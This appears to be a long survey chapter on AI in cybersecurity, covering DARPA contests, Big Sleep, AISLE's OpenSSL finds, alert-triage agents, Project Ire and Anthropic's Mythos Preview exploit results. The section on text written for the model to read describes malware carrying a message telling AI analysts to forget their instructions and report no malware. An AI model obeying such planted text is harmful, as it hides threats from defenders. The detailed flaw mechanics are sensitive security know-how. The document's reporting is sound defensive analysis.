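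Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, called the final "clear proof of principle" for machine-speed defence in DARPA's announcement of the provisional result (2016). The machines did find, exploit and patch flaws in unfamiliar programs without help, but the programs were small and ran on an artificial system. Brumley's group had earlier run Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for about five minutes each. It found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each, and 250 exploits that would open a command line for the attacker. Finding bugs in real software was therefore already cheap in some cases, but repairing them automatically was harder.

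### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest gave the systems the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java, including curl, Wireshark and systemd. AI companies provided access to their language models. Seven of the 42 original teams reached the final in August 2025, where each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during about 143 hours of play.

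Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code, logs and results of all seven finalists. Several of the researchers had been on the winning team, though people from two other teams and the organisers also took part in the study. *SoK* describes 48 scored challenges containing 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. Some challenges covered a whole project and others only a recent change to one. Every scored project came with harnesses, small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to part of the software. Writing a good harness takes skill, and the contest did not test this work, which people still had to do.

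A correct patch earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. Slow answers lost up to half their points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its total.

In the final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 43 are 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found, though DARPA describes them as 68% of the flaws identified. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Some of the improvement may come from changes in the rules, since the final no longer required a team to prove a flaw itself before it could get credit for a patch.

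The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Eight of the scored challenges had no planted flaw and were included only to test whether a system would find a real one. The maintainers of systemd had already found and fixed one of DARPA's 18.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, far below many of the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle linking these together, so one flaw could count several times. The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws DARPA counted, though seven teams did much of the same work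 and the figure leaves out two years of salaries.

#### How the teams combined fuzzers and models

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Its system, Atlantis, combined several fuzzers, concolic execution and language-model agents. These worked on the same project and shared their inputs, so that one component could continue where another was stuck. The models wrote seeds for the fuzzers and tried to construct crashing inputs themselves.

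Trail of Bits came second with 219.4 points, ten years after failing to qualify for the earlier final. Its system, Buttercup, followed a fixed series of steps and used mid-priced models only where ordinary tools were not enough. Theori came third with 210.7 points and gave the models much more control. Its system, RoboDuck, used models and static-analysis tools to list suspicious places in the code and discard the weaker candidates. One agent then looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to turn that input into a crash. Fuzzers ran in parallel. RoboDuck would have come second if it had not lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

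Six of the seven teams used models to write seeds, and all six had the model write a short Python script that produced the input instead of writing the input directly, presumably because a script can get lengths and compression right. Five teams also gave the fuzzers the inputs from their models' failed attempts to trigger a flaw, since an input that comes close may need only a small random change.

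To see how much of this was necessary, Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per harness in each of three runs. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow more complicated rules. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. For 15 of these, the organisers had shown the systems a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Other flaws could be reached only through compressed data, encoded web addresses or complex PDF structures. A model can read the source, work out the required format and write a script to produce such inputs.

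In 2016, symbolic execution was the main way to get fuzzers past such checks. In 2025 only Atlantis used it, in the concolic form. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a project that adapts the contest systems for everyday use, dropped it from two of Atlantis's three bug-finding parts. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models because several teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing. That inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly by removing the models from a finished system and measuring the effect.

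The models did badly when they had to work through several steps of encryption, because their errors accumulated. Fuzzers got stuck on a program that extracts text from PDFs. The program contained several endless loops, and the fuzzers kept hitting the same one and never reached the others.

The ranking is weak evidence of which design is best, because much of the gap between first and second place came from breakdowns. When compiled for fuzzing, Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped both Buttercup and RoboDuck partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only standard techniques, but used them reliably, would have finished in the top three. They also expect stronger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of 2026, to make simpler systems possible.

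### Big Sleep and SQLite

At the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found a real bug in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. This led Google to choose SQLite for the first large trial of Big Sleep, an agent developed by Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In this trial, the agent ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Google gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, one at a time, and asked whether the current code contained related problems that the change had not fixed. Attackers often find new flaws by looking for variants of old ones, and Google Project Zero (2024) thought a concrete starting point would suit the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

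SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 to stand for the row's identifier. The flaw was in a function that did not handle −1 separately and used it to calculate a position in a short list, which gave −2. The function then wrote to memory just before the start of the list and damaged a pointer stored there. An attacker could probably have exploited this.

The agent's first test failed because it needed an extension that was missing from Google's copy of SQLite. The agent then found a built-in feature that served the same purpose, called generate_series, and wrote a one-line query that crashed the program. It had been looking for a slightly different bug and explained the actual cause properly only after the crash.

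Google reported the flaw in early October 2024. It said SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code had appeared in an official release, so users did not need to install an update. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The flaw found in SQLite during the earlier contest was a less serious kind of memory error.

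SQLite was a difficult target for fuzzers by then. When the fuzzer AFL was new, it produced 22 crashes in SQLite within half an hour, as Feng (2017) recalls in *Many Birds One Stone*, and SQLite's developers made it part of their regular testing. But one of the standard harnesses left out the faulty extension, and another contained an older version of the function. Google then ran AFL on a suitable version for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw. Reaching new code was little help because triggering the flaw required a particular value in code that other inputs already reached.

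This was a single find, and AFL is poorly suited to testing database queries because a random change makes most of them invalid. The Big Sleep team called the results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably be at least as effective.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

Fifteen months later, the evidence from ordinary software was much stronger. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts a large share of the world's internet traffic, and researchers have examined it for decades. On 27 January 2026 its developers released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, and the security firm AISLE (2026) announced that its researchers had found all of them using AI.

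OpenSSL's own notice, Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, supports AISLE's claim to the finds, though Hamza of Metadust had independently reported one of the flaws. The notice rates one flaw high, one moderate and ten low in severity. It credits people at AISLE, so it doesn't show how much of the work the firm's software did alone. It also lists only flaws that OpenSSL accepted, so readers can't tell how many false candidates AISLE had to discard.

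The high-severity flaw was a buffer overflow like the one in the user-name example, but with a value taken from an encrypted message. OpenSSL copied the value before checking whether the message was genuine, so an attacker did not need a key. The moderate flaw was another overflow, but exploiting it required a user to open a malicious file of a type that normally holds the user's own private keys.

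Some of the low-severity flaws are more interesting as evidence of what AI can find, because they need not cause a crash and an ordinary fuzzer would probably miss them. With certain signing methods, one OpenSSL command silently ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. Someone could alter the rest, and the same command would still accept the signature. Another flaw could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted.

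Some of the flaws dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* (2026). AISLE also proposed fixes, and says OpenSSL used them for five of the 12 flaws. Mraz likewise names AISLE staff among the developers of five fixes, one of them written jointly with another developer. AISLE reports six further bugs that OpenSSL's developers fixed before the faulty code was released, as had happened with SQLite.

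The flaws that had already reached users took longer to fix. AISLE reported the high-severity flaw on 14 December 2025, 44 days before the fix came out. It had first reported the moderate one on 11 September, 138 days before the release, and Hamza separately reported the same flaw only 33 days after AISLE did.

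## Language models that analyse malware and threat actors

Defenders depend on alerts to catch intruders who are already inside a network, since fixing flaws doesn't remove them. Language models might close the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described in 2010, between noticing unusual activity and knowing what it means. A model can search the logs around an alert, read a suspicious program, compare the program's behaviour with descriptions of past attacks and write the report. These tasks used to require a trained person.

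The main reason to use language models for this work is the number of alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes one such system, reports that a company's security team often receives tens of thousands of alerts a day. Estimates of the share that are false range from about 40% to nearly 99%. Reviewing 20,000 alerts at five minutes each would take more than 200 people a full working day.

Suppose a detector reports that a program on a payroll clerk's computer has shut down the antivirus software. This could be an attack, or the IT department could be installing a new product.

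### Gathering the evidence

The first step is alert triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on for a closer look. An agent reads the alert, then searches the company's logs to find out where the program came from, who was logged in and whether other computers ran it too. Wrongly closing an alert is worse than wrongly passing one on, because nobody may look at a closed alert again.

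That mistake often starts with a search that finds nothing. The agent might look for downloads in the ten minutes before the alert, although the clerk saved the file the day before. The model may then take the empty result as evidence that nothing is wrong. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by replaying four days of recorded logs that included a multi-stage attack. Five agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, were given 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which the attack had caused.

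Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One, which chose each search after reading the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One design reviewed and revised its verdicts, which corrected 16 but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another wrote and answered questions to check its verdicts, which corrected 25 but made 132 correct ones wrong. The best design, which made up to three searches and then decided, was also the cheapest.

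Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits these jobs among three agents. The first plans the searches and must commit to a verdict. The second looks for contradictions and missing evidence without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The third decides or orders more searches, and it needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to send it to a person. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent about 230 alerts to people, of which about 218 were real attacks.

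This result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. Two detection rules for web-server errors also produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody would have known that beforehand, but it makes the failures of the five earlier designs more informative than AIDA's success. The sample also contained a far higher proportion of attacks than most alert queues. If only 1% of alerts were real, slightly under half of the alerts AIDA passed on would be real at the same error rates, which would still be a large improvement for the analyst.

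A newer model did well on an easier version of the task. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave several models 135 alerts, 80 of them false. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false ones and did well on the real ones. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the models did not have to decide where to look. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the better model and how much from the evidence supplied.

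### Reading the program: Project Ire

If the agent finds the program that shut down the antivirus software, someone still has to work out what else the program does, usually without its source code. This is called reverse engineering. The main tool for it is a decompiler, which turns machine code into something resembling source code, but generally without the original comments or the names of variables and functions.

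In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, a prototype agent that analyses a file and decides whether it is malware, without any information about where it came from. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, ordinary analysis tools first identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth examining. The frameworks angr and Ghidra then reconstruct the control flow, a map of which pieces of code can lead to which others. The language model works through the program function by function, using decompilers, documentation searches and sandboxes, which are isolated machines where a program can run without doing harm. It summarises the important functions and adds each result to a log called the chain of evidence. The system then writes a report and classifies the file as malicious or benign. It can also use a validator tool to check the report's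 claims against the chain of evidence and statements from Microsoft's own reverse engineers.

One of the files in Microsoft's tests shut down antivirus software, as the program on the clerk's computer did. Project Ire found a function that listed the process names of antivirus products, and another that searched the running programs and terminated those whose names matched. It correctly called the file malicious, but it also described a third function as a defence against debugging, which would have meant that the author was trying to hinder analysts. The validator flagged that claim as unsupported, and the developers later fixed the problem by changing the decompiler's rules. The decompiler had apparently given the model a misleading translation of the code, so errors can arise before the model starts its analysis.

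A malware verdict is harder to check than a bug report, because no test confirms that a program is malicious in the way a crash confirms a memory error. An IT department's remote-control tool and an intruder's may contain much the same code. The difference is who installed the tool and why, but Project Ire analyses only the file.

Microsoft reported two tests of the system, measuring precision, the share of flagged files that are malware, and recall, the share of all malware that the system flags. The first test used Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the harmless ones came from Windows Update. Precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83, and the system wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless files. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools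 had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts to review. Precision was 0.89 and recall was 0.26, and the system wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files.

Recall dropped mostly because the second set was harder. Microsoft's figures imply that a little over half the files in each set were malware, so the mix hardly changed. Other tools had already failed on the files in the second set. These files were also too new to be covered in the language models' training data, which might have included information about some of the public drivers.

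The figures imply that about 2,200 out of 4,000 such files would be malware. Project Ire would flag roughly 650 files, nearly 580 of them correctly. Of the 3,350 or so it did not flag, about 1,600, or roughly half, would be malware. A "malicious" verdict on a hard file was therefore strong evidence, but a "benign" verdict was hardly better than none. A system like this can take some work away from experts, but they would still have to check the files it doesn't flag. Both tests date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Microsoft's later project page, *Project Ire*, gives only the driver result.

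The prototype also produced what Microsoft calls a conviction case, a detection strong enough to justify automatic blocking, against malware from an advanced persistent threat (a skilled, patient group that often works for a state). Microsoft says that Project Ire was the first of its reverse engineers, human or machine, to write one for that sample. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, a Microsoft research manager says the agent was right in several cases where it contradicted a human expert, but he does not say how often the expert was right.

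### Matching behaviour to known techniques

Analysts next describe the attack in standard terms. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (what they want to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it). Each technique has a number, such as T1059 for using an operating system's built-in tools to run commands. If the program on the clerk's computer used such a tool to stop the antivirus software, the report would list T1059 and a technique for disabling defences. Another company can then check whether it would notice the same behaviour.

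A model has to match a description to the catalogue's categories, and several may seem to fit. It may also add a technique, such as stealing passwords, because similar attacks usually include it, even when nothing in the logs shows that it happened. The company then investigates a theft that may not have occurred, and anyone trying to identify the attacker works from a false clue.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the daily work of a large technology company's threat-intelligence team, which collects public reports of attacks and turns them into reports for customers. Analysts usually need several hours for one incident. The tests covered choosing which articles to pursue, searching for more information and drafting the report. The models found most of the relevant articles but also accepted many that the experts had rejected. All four had trouble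 matching behaviour to ATT&CK techniques but were noticeably better at writing a coherent account of how the incident happened. A reader may trust the list of techniques more when the account around it reads well.

The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two with extra training on security texts, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The researchers' remedy was to have the models consult outside databases and to let experts correct their drafts.

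### Naming the attacker

Attribution is the attempt to identify who carried out an attack. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) breaks it into smaller questions, such as whether the techniques match a known group's history, whether an internet address appeared in earlier attacks, and whether the code or the wording of an email has a familiar style. A model can compare this evidence with far more old reports than a person could remember, but attackers can share, buy or imitate nearly all of the evidence.

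The WhisperGate attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022 was hard to attribute even though investigators had plenty of evidence. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, trace how the attributions by Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike changed over time. Technical and intelligence reports eventually pointed to Ember Bear, which is Unit 29155 of Russia's military intelligence service. But some indicators (traces such as file fingerprints and internet addresses) overlapped with those of Sandworm, another unit of the same service. ChatGPT found strong evidence for Ember Bear, especially after extra training or when the researchers supplied more intelligence. Adamov and Carlsson conclude that properly trained AI can solve the attribution problem, but a single case is weak support for that, particularly because the researchers had established the answer before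 they asked the model. A fairer test would use an attack that nobody had yet publicly attributed and check the model's answer against independent evidence that emerged later.

Attackers also plant false clues about who they are. They can copy text from another group's tools into their own program, or compile it during another country's working hours. This can fool human experts too, but a model that looks for resemblance to earlier reports relies on the very similarities the attacker has faked. Asking whether a clue might be false doesn't settle the matter, because a good forgery and a genuine trace can look identical in the file.

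It is hard to measure how well models attribute attacks, because attackers rarely confess and the "correct" answer in a test set is usually a company's or government's judgement. Governments may base theirs on intercepted messages or informants, which a model reading logs and files doesn't have. A model trained on published reports can learn to repeat the usual attributions, including mistaken ones, and a test built from similar reports will count those answers as correct.

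*CyLens* (2025), a paper on models specialised for threat intelligence, reports that GPT-4o named the right threat actor 40.31% of the time and a much smaller specialised model did so 83.74% of the time. In one example, the attackers had used a well-known flaw called Log4Shell, and the expected answer was Mirai. OpenAI's o1 wrote only "outside attacker", which the researchers counted as a failure. But Mirai is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and its source code has been public since 2016, so naming it identifies the malware but not who was using it.

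The attacker's name matters less to the payroll clerk's employer than the earlier steps. Whoever sent the program, the employer has to remove it, change the passwords and find out how it got in. A wrong name does more harm when a government uses it to justify sanctions or retaliation. A cautious report would say that the behaviour resembles a certain group's and list the evidence, so that others can disagree.

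### Trials with human analysts

Most controlled trials of these tools come from Microsoft and concern its own products. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant, now called Security Copilot, that summarises incidents, explains scripts and suggests responses. About half of 147 security professionals, chosen at random, used Copilot, and everyone investigated the same two staged attacks. On multiple-choice questions, those with Copilot scored an average of 9.74 out of 15, 7% higher than the others' 9.07. They needed 23% less time for the same quality of work, though they were 26% slower on the shortest task, perhaps because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft described the results as "astounding" in *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a marketing summary.

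A separate trial with 149 novices found larger gains, with Copilot users answering 35% more questions correctly. They thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about five minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues point out that many in that group gave up early. Still, users evidently estimate their time savings poorly.

The participants also summarised an incident, and the professionals with Copilot included 49% more of the key facts. They were allowed to paste in Copilot's own summary. The language model that graded the summaries had no instructions to look for claims unsupported by the evidence. The trial therefore measured what Copilot helped people include, but not how often their summaries contained confident false statements, the error that critics worry about most.

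A later trial did look at how people react to wrong verdicts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave each of 167 analysts 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. One group worked alone, another saw an agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation, and a third got the emails in the agent's order of priority without being told why.

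In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from skipping emails that the agent classified as harmless. The 6.5-fold figure assumes a perfect agent, because the agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, only 11 of which were malicious. The gain was 3.1 times with more malicious emails in the queue and an agent that missed one in five of them and was right about 80% of the time when it flagged an email.

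Bono attached false verdicts to some emails to test how analysts respond when the agent is wrong. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working alone. When it labelled a harmless email malicious, the two groups did about equally badly. So the analysts questioned the agent's alarms more than its reassurances.

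Microsoft's product closes the emails that its agent considers harmless, and Bono argues that this is right because analysts tend to agree with the agent about them. The trial gives some reason to doubt this. Analysts missed wrongly cleared emails 46% of the time, so if an agent missed 20 of every 100 malicious emails, people reviewing its "harmless" pile would catch about 11 of those 20. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much harm one phishing email can do. However, analysts working alone wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails.

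There is little evidence from outside Microsoft. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported that analysts with an AI tool were faster and more accurate than those without, in a trial with 148 participants and two alerts. Dropzone AI, which makes the tool, calls the study independent, although its name is on the report. Data from real workplaces also suggest a benefit. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025) found fewer alerts per incident and fewer reopened cases among users of generative AI, but they warn that other differences between users and non-users might explain this.

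Supporters of automation also argue that people are now too slow to respond to attacks. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days, and comparable activity a year later that took 85 minutes and spread from 10 targeted users to 3,000. At that speed, an analyst who reaches the alert a few hours later is too late. Microsoft says its agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, but the announcement gives no error rate for them. One reasonable compromise is to let agents quickly take actions that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting a computer for an hour, and to require a person's approval for the rest.

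### Text written for the model to read

Any material these systems read may contain text chosen by the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in that text in the hope that the model will follow them instead of its user's. In June 2025 someone anonymously uploaded malware to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. The malware contained a message telling any AI that read it to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the message in tests and continued their analysis.

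The malware looked unfinished, and Check Point thought the attempt was far from working. But the firm expects better attempts, because malware authors developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape sandboxes once defenders began running suspicious files in them. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (2026) warns that agents that read programs are vulnerable to this kind of deception, and found no earlier academic work on defending them. An attacker may not need to deliver a program. Systems that log failed logins often record the user name entered, so an instruction typed into that field could reach the model that triages the alert.

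An obvious injection can expose the malware, since ordinary software has no reason to address an AI analyst and a simple filter can search for such text. Attackers can disguise the text to avoid this. Defenders can limit the damage by preventing the agent from changing anything on a real machine, and by checking its claims against the output of ordinary tools, as Project Ire's validator does. But this check works better against invented claims than against omissions, and an attacker wants the model to omit something. The attack is also most useful to an attacker where a "harmless" verdict closes the case without further human review.

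## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations. On the same day it launched Project Glasswing, in which those organisations use the model to search their own software and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to the maintainers.

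Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not train it specifically for security work, and that its skill at such work came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help. If this is right, other companies' models will probably acquire the same skill as they get better at programming, even if no one intends it.

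### How the model searches

The set-up is simpler than those of the 2025 contest finalists, which combined their models with fuzzers. Mythos Preview works as an agent on an isolated computer that holds a project's source code and a running copy of the software. Its short prompt is essentially a request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw and runs the software to test it, sometimes adding code that prints intermediate values. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw with a proof of concept.

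Hundreds of copies of the model given the same prompt would tend to find the same few flaws. To avoid this, the model first rates each file in the project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords gets a 5. The copies then each concentrate on a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones.

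When one copy of the model reports a flaw, another copy reads the report and decides whether the flaw is real and worth attention. This step mainly filters out flaws that are real but would affect hardly anyone. Because both copies are the same model, the second may well repeat the first's mistakes. Anthropic has human experts check the most severe findings before it reports them to the maintainers.

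Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. AddressSanitizer, the tool that detects writes outside a buffer, either reports an error or doesn't. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced 112 bug reports about the browser Firefox, and all of them were correct. The same accuracy can't be assumed for flaws like the administrator's page without a password, because no tool can determine what the software should allow.

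The researchers also had Mythos Preview look for unknown flaws, instead of testing it on old ones, because it couldn't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. When they asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

### Two old flaws

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. The flaw that Mythos Preview found dates from 1998 and was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data complete and in order. TCP numbers the bytes it sends. The receiving machine reports which ones have arrived, and the sending machine keeps a list of the gaps so that it can send those bytes again. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 have arrived, the list contains one gap, from 11 to 14. When a new report comes in, the sender removes any gap that has been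 filled and adds any new gap to the end of the list.

The programmers had made two mistakes. First, the code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This was harmless by itself, because a report for bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as one for bytes 1 to 10. Second, if a single report removed the only gap and added a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and the machine crashed. It looked impossible for one report to do both, because its range would have to start both before the gap and after the highest byte received so far.

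But TCP's numbers have a fixed size and go back to zero when they run out, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, half past nine is five and a half hours before three and also five and a half hours after four. OpenBSD compared its numbers in the same circular way, which works as long as they are close together. A start on the far side of the circle could pass both tests, and because of the first mistake, nothing ruled out such a start.

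This probably explains why the flaw lasted 27 years. A reviewer who considered the mistakes one at a time would have found the first harmless and the second unreachable. To trigger the flaw, random testing would have needed a connection in the right state and a number from a tiny part of a range of 4.3 billion values.

The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. The H.264 video format divides each frame into small blocks and groups them into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Each entry can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, but the counter that numbers the slices can go much higher. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. If someone makes a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice also gets the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treats an empty entry as part of that slice. It then writes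 a few bytes outside the memory it has set aside.

Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so ordinary files never cause the error. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. More runs were unlikely to help, since the line fails for only one value. The 3x + 7 example and the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found were difficult for fuzzers for the same reason. A model that reads the code can notice that one number has two meanings, then build a file to confirm the flaw. The confusion over 65,535 dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

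The OpenBSD flaw let a stranger crash a machine over the network but not take control of it, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Finding the flaws took many attempts. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about 1,000 times. The runs cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

According to the blogger tosanjay, several other teams soon found the FFmpeg flaw using their own AI tools rather than Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had already published the flaw by then, and a flaw is much easier to find when you know roughly where it is.

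### From flaws to exploits

Before April 2026, AI models had already found software flaws but had rarely written exploits for them without human help. Anthropic had earlier spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts by Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws the model had found in Firefox, and only two succeeded. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview. A few weeks later, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two academic benchmarks.

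| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: successful attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects: full control of a program | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |

The Firefox result is the most quoted and requires the most careful interpretation. The models attacked a stand-in for the part of Firefox that runs web page code, without the sandbox that isolates this part from the rest of the computer. A working exploit in the test would therefore not by itself take over a real user's machine. Many of the 181 successful exploits almost certainly used the same flaws.

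In the test on open-source projects, each model had one try at each of about 7,000 places where roughly 1,000 projects accept input. The researchers graded the worst crash from each try on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second level only once. Mythos Preview reached the top level ten times, each time in fully patched software. Ten is a small share of 7,000, but the model made only one try at each place.

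ExploitGym, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, gave the models more help. They received a description of a known flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to write an exploit with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of the flaws and Opus 4.6 on under 2%. If attempts that exploited a different flaw are also counted, the totals rise to 226 successes for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6.

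Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, whose company built the Mayhem system that won DARPA's 2016 contest, created ExploitBench. It tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The benchmark gave models the fix for each flaw but kept an important defence, V8's internal sandbox, switched on. Mythos Preview was the only model tested that could reliably get out of the sandbox. The only other system on the benchmark's scoreboard to gain full control did so for two of the 41 flaws, using proprietary software around its model.

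All these V8 flaws were public, so the model might have seen exploits for them in training, but at least one success is hard to explain that way. For a flaw from 2023, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the published ones worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with another expert, and the two had dismissed it as too complex. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, and the benchmark's creators then checked the results and transcripts.

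The model's work on recently fixed flaws affects ordinary users more immediately. Turning a published fix into an exploit has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the CVE number of a Linux flaw and the identifier of the change that fixed it. In one case it produced a complete exploit, which also required a second flaw, in under a day for less than $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

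The model found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' systems separate on a shared cloud computer, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

Serious attacks on browsers and phones usually chain several flaws together. The first might let an attacker run code inside a browser's sandbox, and the others let the attacker reach the rest of the computer. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had chained four flaws to escape a browser's protections, but they could give few details because the flaws were still unfixed. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five such chains in full, all built by a newer research model that Anthropic has not released.

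The Chrome and Safari attacks each needed one click from the user. The Chrome attack combined four flaws to run code outside the sandbox, while the Safari attack let one website obtain information from another, according to TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). Another attack ran code on a Linux machine without any action by a user. The other two got past an Android lock screen and disabled Windows machines over a network. All five were laboratory tests, and the software's makers had fixed the reported flaws by the time of publication, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). Because these five successes were selected, they can't establish how often the model would succeed. But the Chrome attack does answer the main objection to the Firefox test, because it had to get through the sandbox, which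 the Firefox test left out.

### What Glasswing's participants found

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The free use can cover searching for flaws and drafting fixes, but not paying people to review the drafts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June.

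Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the first partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

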